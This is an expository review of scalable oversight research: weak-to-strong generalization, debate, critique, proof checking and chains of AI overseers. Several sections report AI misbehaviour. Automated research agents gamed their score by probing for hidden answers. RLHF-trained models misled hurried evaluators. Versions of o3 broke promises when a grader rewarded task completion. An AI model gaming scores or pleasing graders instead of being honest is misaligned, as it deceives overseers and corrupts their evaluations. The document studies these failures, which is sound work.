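The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 72% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, a score of 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0. A student with a high score can still make many mistakes. With this supervisor and ceiling, a student scoring 0.97 would be wrong 20.6% of the time.

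Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They hoped that a strong model would already have learned most of what it needs from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, so that the labels would only have to show it which task to do. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.

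The results were much worse for predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so the method did worst at the task that matters most for supervising other training.

The kind of mistake a supervisor makes probably matters as much as the number. If a supervisor labels 1,000 similar files and errs at random in a fifth of them, 800 labels still give the correct answer, and the student can learn it. If she instead mislabels every case involving two customers with the same name, her error is consistent and the student can easily learn to repeat it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result in a simplified mathematical model, where pretraining can let a student surpass its supervisor, but the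 student's progress then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

Human biases may be especially easy for future models to copy. Burns and colleagues caution that these models will probably represent human behavior in detail, whereas GPT-4 may have had no comparable representation of the small model that supervised it. The student models in their experiments already copied some of their supervisors' errors, though larger students did so less.

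Reward models can also do worse on kinds of data they weren't trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested this with preference data. The best weak-to-strong method matched training on correct labels when the data were familiar. On unfamiliar data, it fell 5.45 percentage points short of a model trained on correct labels for those data. Weak supervision caused little of this shortfall, since even models trained on correct labels for the original data fell 5.22 points short. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed nearly all of the shortfall.

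### AI agents researching the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on predicting which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap.

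Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings with the others, while a remote server scored the results. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. One of their less intuitive methods kept only the half of the labels that best fitted how the strong model grouped similar examples, and it reached 0.75.

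The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the most effective one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human-tuned code result. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. This test used only one method and a simple way of scoring, so a better attempt might succeed.

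The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one skipped the supervisor and had the student pick the most common answer to each problem. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found, but they had also allowed unlimited entries, so even legitimate methods could overfit to the test. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and the results on mathematics and code are a better guide.

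A later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made cheating harder. Agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They never saw the test questions, a monitor read their code, and one test for each behaviour stayed hidden from them entirely. The top method improved results on the hidden tests for all ten behaviours, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked against a single test, they didn't produce a method that generalised, which is a reason to judge a model in several different ways.

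Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they could use a benchmark to test whether a fix worked, instead of relying on a person's fallible judgement. The weak-to-strong experiments had the same advantage, since the correct answers were already known in both cases.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody knows the full answer but many people know part of it. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

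The system chooses among K options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each case, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in her field. If she says no, she has ruled out one option. A system that has the right answer never picks an option that she has correctly ruled out. One that has a wrong answer picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). So if q is the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option,

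accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a q of 90%, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The specialists have measured the system's accuracy even though none could have diagnosed every patient.

These judgements carry less information than full answers. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) judgements. In this example, matching 100 full answers takes 386 judgements, but with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it takes 7,100. The estimate also multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so if the specialists' mistakes shift q by two points, the estimate moves by six points with four options and by 30 with 16.

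In tests on medical abstracts, the method estimated a system's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% measured with ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, it estimated 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgements from existing answers, so the judgements contained none of the mistakes that real specialists would make. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for agent designs, and the resulting designs beat hand-designed ones.

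The method suits questions too broad for any one person but not for all the specialists together. It doesn't help if the answer is beyond every specialist, or if the task can't be turned into a choice between clear options. It is also better for accountability than for redress. If specialists can rule out one of four options, they catch only a third of the system's wrong answers, so most misdiagnosed patients would not be identified.

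### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on people's judgements may learn to win approval instead of doing the work well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: the one developers want to give, for correct work; the ratings given by hurried people; and the automatic score that imitates those ratings. Training uses the automatic score, so the score can rise while the work gets no better.

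One study trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. They approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, though its correctness barely changed. They also accepted wrong work more often, by about 24 percentage points for the story questions and 18 for the programs. Some models had learned to invent supporting evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to use.

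Part of this evidence has since been seriously challenged. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories. Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that feedback can teach models to mislead.

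The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary feedback training. It is more relevant when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check the answer it gives. Training can then only make the model more persuasive. Human judges could be in much the same position as that reward model if they supervise a model far more competent than they are.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct test for grader-pleasing in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then behaves as its grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it has learned about the grader. Stating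 the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may recognise that as a test.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task that it couldn't complete without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results:

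| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, but learning that the company's leadership wanted honesty had very little effect.

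The same tendency grew during training when the choice was between harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, though the increase was weaker and less certain on some tests. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. That model shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These results don't measure the version of o3 that OpenAI released, but they are good evidence that training for capability can make a model's honesty depend on who is grading it.

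### Passing the audit

Organisations learn to please their examiners too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Christiano and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which applies to companies and models alike.

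When a company cheats, some people inside it usually know, and investigators can question them and read their emails. A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. In tests designed to reveal attempts to please the grader, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so a developer who relied on the reasoning would have missed some cases.

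Developers can run an experiment that regulators can't. Højmark and colleagues did the equivalent, with a model, of making two copies of the phone company, convincing one that inspectors care only about speed and the other that they care only about accuracy, and comparing what happens.

Punishing a failed test can backfire with both companies and models. A company may fix only the files the auditor opened. A model trained to pass an honesty test it failed may become honest, or it may learn only that this kind of test rewards honesty. Its scores on similar tests would look the same either way. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training and make them hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

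### Success when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can't calculate the performance gap recovered for work that nobody can mark, because the student's accuracy and the ceiling both require correct answers. But they can test a training method on problems that the supervisor can't solve but someone else has, and withhold the answers until training ends. A good method should recover most of the gap on these problems and keep doing so as the gap widens. One good result isn't enough to establish that. With the same supervisor, Burns and colleagues' larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles.

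Success should also mean that the model behaves well whatever it has learned about the grader. It has to keep its promises in both of Højmark and colleagues' conditions. A small difference between their two copies isn't enough, since a model that always broke its promises would show no difference. Supervisors should also catch most of the faults that testers have planted in the model's work, including kinds that didn't appear in its training.

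Some work that people can't judge, such as a forecast or an economic policy, can eventually be checked against what happens, but a result that takes ten years comes too late to train the next model. Until then, trusting a model on unchecked problems means assuming that they resemble the checked ones in the ways that matter. That assumption may be reasonable for a model that drafts replies to customers. If a model could delete a hospital's records, the hospital also needs a safeguard that works when training has failed, such as not giving the model the password.

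## Judging work the overseer could not have produced

A supervisor can sometimes check work that she couldn't have done herself, because finding an answer can be much harder than recognising one. Suppose a courier must divide six parcels, weighing 3, 5, 8, 9, 14 and 17 kilograms, between two vans so that both carry the same load. There are 32 ways to divide them. If someone suggests putting 5, 9 and 14 in one van, the courier only has to add up each side to see that both total 28. With 40 parcels there are about 550 billion ways, but checking one still takes only a few minutes of addition.

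The suggested division is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets a weak checker confirm an answer without repeating the search. The courier doesn't have to trust the AI system that found the division or understand how it was found, so the gap in competence between them does no harm.

A quick check may not be possible when the system reports that no equal division exists, because it has no division to show. Sometimes there is a short reason, such as an odd total weight, but nobody knows a quick check that works for every list of parcels.

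### What a proof checker settles

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but a long one can be too hard for people to check. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and software checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules.

In August 2026 Anthropic had its Claude model write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for eleven days, and the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof runs to 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes to finish. Because Lean checked the proof, people could know that the theorem follows without reading all those lines.

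Someone still has to read the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed, since a false statement can't be proved. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be true and easy to prove, but its proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

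Some statements are also very long once they include all their definitions. Axiom, an AI company, formalised the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of finite symmetry), and a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what it proved. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines before anyone starts to prove it.

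The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

Software that checks proofs can have faults too. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that affected whether its verdicts were sound. But a fault is easier to look for in one small program than in 13 million lines, and everyone who uses the program has a reason to look.

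### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much work can remain for people after the software has finished. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced one in October 2026. It took the proof to a committee of five experts who had neither expected nor asked for it, led by the physicist David Gross.

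The Lean check settled whether the proof was valid. On 3 November the committee said it was concentrating instead on whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. The informal material was 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

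The committee found a gap of this kind. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A proof of such a theorem shows that something with the listed properties exists, but if the list is too short, something other than Yang–Mills theory might also have them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

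The software could not have found this gap, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. Finding the gap required experts who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, though they didn't have to be able to produce the proof themselves. Their review took several weeks.

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Credit is a matter of accountability, separate from whether the proof is valid. The committee faced criticism for withholding the material during its review. It defended a short delay but concluded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. It released everything else it held, marked as unassessed.

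The same issue arose with OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. The proof has a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one.

A certificate can also show that a result is true without anyone knowing why. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. A company could likewise have a proof that a program meets its specification even though none of its engineers understands the program. The proof may be enough for the company to run the program safely, but not to modify it or explain a design choice to a court.

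### A critic that points to the flaw

Most work comes without a proof, but another model can make it easier to check by pointing out possible flaws, a method researchers call critique. A reader who would never find an error in 40 pages may recognise it at once if the critique gives the page and line.

The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 unpublished research problems with answers written by experts. GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90% of them, as Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The organisers gave the model the experts' answers to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. It instead identified subtle errors in the experts' work, and turned out to have answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. The physicists could confirm these errors even though they hadn't found them.

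One of those experts, Andreas Karch, now has the model check an old paper of his every day and says it nearly always reports something. How useful this is depends on how many of the reported errors are real. Earlier research found that model-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, but that the critiques also include problems that don't exist. Each false alarm takes the reader time to check, and a reader who sees many may start to ignore the critiques.

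A critic may also fail to mention a flaw. If one model writes a plan and a copy of that model checks it, both may miss the same flaw. Training that rewards the critic for exposing errors encourages a more thorough search, and debate builds this opposition into the procedure by having models argue against each other.

### A debate, move by move

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, who picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

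Suppose an agent has copied a company's customer records to a new database and wants permission to delete the original. The manager who must decide can look up records but can't read the code that copied them.

- The proposer claims that the copy is complete and the original is safe to delete.
- The critic replies that the copy has 40 fewer customers than the original.
- The proposer explains that 40 customers appeared twice, and the copying program merged the duplicates.
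- The critic answers that at least one pair aren't duplicates, and gives the numbers of two accounts in the original that share a name but have different addresses and birth dates.

The manager opens the two accounts. If they belong to different people, the critic wins and she refuses permission. If they belong to the same person, the critic lied or made a mistake, and loses. Either way, she settles a dispute about a database of perhaps two million customers by comparing two records. She relied on the debaters to narrow their disagreement to something she could check herself.

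### What the theory promises

The main theoretical result in the 2018 paper is that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly decide any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. PSPACE is the set of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It almost certainly includes questions far beyond what the judge could work out alone.

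Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, set out the logic. Let x be the question, y the proposed answer, c₁ to c₂ₙ the arguments that the two sides make in turn, and v the judge's verdict. For questions of this kind, y is correct exactly when

∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ … ∀c₂ₙ : v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = true.

The proposer wins if it has an opening argument from which it can answer whatever the opponent replies, at every turn, until the judge accepts. If each side can choose among ten arguments and they make ten moves in all, ten billion debates are possible. The judge needs to read only one, because each side picks its best move every time. If the proposer wins that debate, the opponent had no better arguments to make.

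Debate therefore applies to some answers that have no certificate. If the courier's AI system claims that 40 parcels can't be divided equally, its opponent must produce an equal division. If the opponent can't, the courier accepts the claim.

But this is sound only if the opponent would have found a division if one existed, which is what "optimal play" assumes. An opponent that gave up after searching a million of the 550 billion possibilities would let a false claim win. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later weakened the assumption by designing protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more.

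The theorem also assumes that the judge always evaluates the last step correctly and that both players play perfectly. It doesn't show that training will produce such players.

Lechner and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about this picture of an AI system's advantage. They think a very capable system is more likely to know things people haven't learned than to solve arbitrary, extremely hard computational problems. For example, a system that has learned from millions of scans which faint shadows become tumours may have no step-by-step argument to show a judge.

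### Errors that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can win by making an argument too long to refute. Suppose it offers a hundred-step argument that a new bridge design is safe, and one step is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If the judge requires a specific objection, the honest debater has to guess, with a one in a hundred chance of being right. If the judge instead accepts a general protest that there must be an error somewhere, even a sound long argument can't win.

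Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people played the debaters. The problem arises when the honest debater can't locate the error in a dishonest argument. The dishonest debater may not know where it is either, so cross-examination won't reveal it.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial answer. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the chosen claim until they reach a claim the judge can check.

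With this procedure, the honest side can act as estimator and give each of the hundred steps a 99% chance of being right, without having to locate the faulty one. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so the judge shouldn't treat the bridge as safe. The dishonest prover can't easily attack these estimates, because it doesn't know which step is wrong either.

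But an honest prover with a hundred correct steps may also face estimates of 99% for each step and 37% for the whole argument. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, where small errors in the estimates for the parts don't overturn the verdict on the whole. A conclusion with several independent lines of support may pass, but one that depends on every step of a long argument may not. For stable arguments, the honest prover can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

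### Early experiments with hidden evidence

In the first experiment, reported in the 2018 paper, two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw only six pixels in all. The classifier was right 59% of the time with six random pixels and 89% of the time with six that the debaters chose.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in natural language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%.

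Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which an AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. Khan's team found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, including when the consultants defended a wrong answer, so the judges' accuracy fell as the consultants improved.

However, because the story was hidden from the judges, debaters could help simply by finding the relevant passage. The benefit shrank in experiments where judges could see the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when they couldn't see the evidence, but the results were mixed when they could.

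Consultancy might also work better in practice than in tests that make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, because a model would usually argue for the answer it had reached.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both of these advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the same judge heard only from the solver.

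The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with F1, which combines how many of a judge's rejections are justified with how many wrong answers it rejects. If 100 solutions are wrong and a judge rejects 80 solutions, 60 of them wrong ones, those shares are 75% and 60%, and F1 is

2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

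They calculated F1 for correct solutions in the same way and averaged the two, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
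| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the small differences in the other two could be due to chance. With simpler instructions, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake.

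Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judge also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection as an opinion to summarise. The size of the gap in solving ability doesn't explain the difference between the pairs, because the second pair had a larger gap than the first but gained nothing.

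Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the result. But a company can test both conditions on problems with known answers before it relies on a critic. It can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A solution, one independent critique and a verdict gave most of the benefit with less work. The theory depends on long exchanges, but many coding disputes end as soon as the critic supplies an input that breaks the program. Questions without such a simple counterexample may need more rounds.

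All the judges in this experiment were AI models, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a critic.

### When people simply defer

People who review a model's answers may look like successful overseers when they are mostly deferring to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied reviewers who knew that a model was usually, but not always, right.

In one study, 192 people answered two-option questions that would be hard without specialist knowledge, both before and after discussing each question with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. When a model is right 75% of the time, a procedure that encourages doubt can do harm on three times as many questions as it can help.

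In another study, people read GPT-4's long answers and checked them with online research. One group also received guidance from the model on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked questions over with a language model, in ordinary conversation, not debate, did better than either people or the model alone, which seemed a good sign for oversight. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from this experiment and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that some of them used their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

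A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and herself working alone, without any skill at judging the model. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions with four options each. The person knows the answers to 20, of which the model gets 14 right. If she answers those 20 and accepts the model's answers to the other 80, of which 56 are right, she scores 76. Alone, she would score about 40 by guessing on the questions she doesn't know. But if a newer model gets 19 of her 20 right, she can add only one correct answer, however long she talks with it.

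The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway. But it shows why an experiment on oversight should compare its method with simply accepting the model's answer.

### Mistakes by the judge

Most theory treats the judge as infallible. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who questions one AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. She decides beforehand how much evidence she needs to accept a claim. Each check the system passes adds evidence, and she rejects the claim if any check fails or she runs out of time.

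One example is a check on the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, A and B. To test whether the product is C, the reviewer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the tables, and the system can't tailor a wrong answer to the check because it doesn't know r in advance.

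If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a wrong product passes five such checks at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. If she gets 1% of checks wrong, a wrong product can pass each check with a probability of up to 51%, and all five with a probability of up to 3.5%. A correct product still passes all five at least 95% of the time. With ten checks, the risk of accepting a wrong product falls to about 0.1%, but a correct one may pass only 90% of the time. If fatigue raises her error rate to 5%, she may reject as many as 40% of correct products over ten checks.

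The method needs checks with a known chance of exposing an error. If a conference schedule has 200 requirements and one clash, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the clash. The organiser would need 598 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she would do better to go through all 200 requirements. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another, with no people involved. The answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and models but not others.

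Wrong verdicts may do more damage when a model learns from them. Lechner and colleagues study training by debate, where the debaters never see the correct answer, only the judge's verdict. They construct problems on which the debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k. With ordinary labels, k wrong ones lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term. If d is 10, 50 wrong verdicts could therefore lead to on the order of 500 mistakes, while 50 wrong labels would lead to something nearer 50.

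This is a worst case for specially constructed problems, and the effect of a judge's errors may be much smaller on real tasks. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will train a model that is wrong 1% of the time. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that debaters can learn if they cooperate but can't learn if each tries only to win, so competition isn't always the best way to use a judge.

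### Where each method fits

In a debate, as in a hearing, two sides present their cases to someone who knows less than they do but has the authority to decide. Debate therefore suits the parts of oversight where that person has time to listen to both.

A 2,000-word debate takes more than eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so it can't help an engineer intervene when she has 40 seconds to save a database. She could use one when approving a migration plan the day before. A critique that names one command and one reason might be short enough for a live warning, but she would still have to check it.

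**Accountability.** Debate and critique can help an auditor recognise faults she would otherwise miss. In the earlier sampling example, an inspector who recognised one fault in five needed 459 checks to be almost sure of finding a fault. If a critic helped her recognise three in five, she would need 152. Reading the critique would make each check longer, but the total time would still fall unless the time per check tripled. Debate and critique can be used similarly to score work for training, since no customer is waiting while the judge decides.

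When a customer seeks redress over a phone bill, one AI system could argue for her and another for the phone company, and an official could settle the appeal by comparing the address on the bill with the one on her account. This would help people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know which document matters. It would be fair only if both sides had equally capable systems and the same records. If the company's system is better, the official may rule for the company even when the customer is right.

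Proofs and tests can serve all three functions if people can write down exactly what they want. Software could compare every record in the two databases and refuse to delete the original unless they match. This preset limit works at the agent's speed, and an engineer can intervene when the comparison fails. An auditor can run the same comparison a year later without trusting the company's account. A customer whose record is missing can point to the failed comparison as evidence, and the company can use it to find everyone else whose record is missing.

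A proof establishes only that a system met its written specification. Australia's Robodebt software averaged people's incomes as its designers intended. A valid proof that it had done the arithmetic correctly would not have made the debts it calculated lawful.

### Questions that nobody can write down exactly

One objection to all these methods is that most social and ethical questions cannot be stated exactly. Nobody can define in Lean when a home is unsafe enough to take a child from it. An agency that tried would have to use things it can count, such as missed appointments, and a system could satisfy that definition and still get the decision wrong. Zhang and colleagues exclude such questions from their model, which covers only statements with a definite truth value. Elasky and colleagues measured their gains on code and puzzles.

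One reply is that people don't have to write down the whole question. Some formal versions of debate treat a task as a calculation that occasionally needs a person's judgement. These judgements define what counts as correct, and the procedure is designed so that a few are enough to expose a wrong claim. In a child protection case with 300 documents, the debaters might agree on the dates, the injuries and what the doctor said, and disagree only on whether a father's explanation is believable. Software can check the dates, leaving a social worker free to spend her time on the explanation.

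The reply works best when a case divides into separate parts, and many cases don't. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. A social worker who rules only on the father's explanation may likewise miss something obvious to anyone who has read the whole file.

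Because the theory defines the judge's answers as correct, it also leaves out the judge's own bias. The American judges that Green discusses were often harsher on Black defendants. If their rulings had defined the right answer, a perfect debate would have reproduced that bias, and every step would have passed the check. A family facing such a judge would still need to be able to appeal to someone else.

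## AI systems overseeing other AI systems

AI models already do much of the checking that people can't keep up with. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding study, and AI models served as judges in many recent debate experiments. These overseers can match the speed and volume of the systems they check, but somebody has to check them too.

One proposal is to arrange the overseers in a chain. People oversee a model whose work they can judge, and that model oversees a somewhat stronger one. Once people trust the stronger model, it oversees the next. At the phone company, an engineer might test model A thoroughly, use A to check B, and use B to check C, which manages the customers' accounts. Each overseer faces a smaller competence gap than the engineer would if she judged C herself. But she has good reason to trust C only if every check in the chain was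 reliable.

### How often a chain would hold

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, estimates how reliable such a chain would be. It treats each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that is trying to defeat it. The players have Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. An overseer rated G beats a model rated H with probability

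1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Some tasks favour the overseer, so a model may be better at catching faults than its general ability suggests. Suppose the last model in the chain is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and the task gives every overseer a 400-point advantage. A single overseer is then level with the last model and wins 50% of the time. If the engineer adds a model halfway between them, each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points stronger, so it has a net lead of 200 points and wins 76% of the time. Both overseers win 58% of the time. With four steps, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but all four win only 52% of the time.

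| Steps | Success with a 400-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

With no advantage, every overseer is weaker than its opponent, and each extra step adds another game that it will probably lose.

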